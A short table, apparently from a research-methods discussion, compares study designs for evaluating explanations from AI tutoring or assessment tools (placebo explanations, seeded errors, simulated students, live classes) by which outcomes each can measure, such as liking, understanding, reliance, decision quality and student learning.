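| Design | Liking | Understanding | Reliance | Decision quality | Student learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews or ratings after a demonstration | Yes | Self-rated only | No | No | No |
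| Transparent and opaque models, simulated students | Of the whole package | Of the whole package, if tested | If advice and responses are recorded | Of the whole package, under the simulation's rules | No |
| Prediction only and true explanation, same predictions | Yes, but not whether content matters | Yes, if tested | Yes, with seeded errors | Yes, if the right answer is known | No |
| All four screens, simulated students | Yes | Yes, if tested | Yes, with seeded errors | Yes, under the simulation's rules | No |
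| All four screens, past records | Yes | Yes, if tested | Yes, with seeded errors | For judging mastery, not choosing tasks | No |
| True explanation and placebo, randomly assigned live classes | Yes | Yes, if tested | Partly, from natural errors | Partly, from later tests | Yes |
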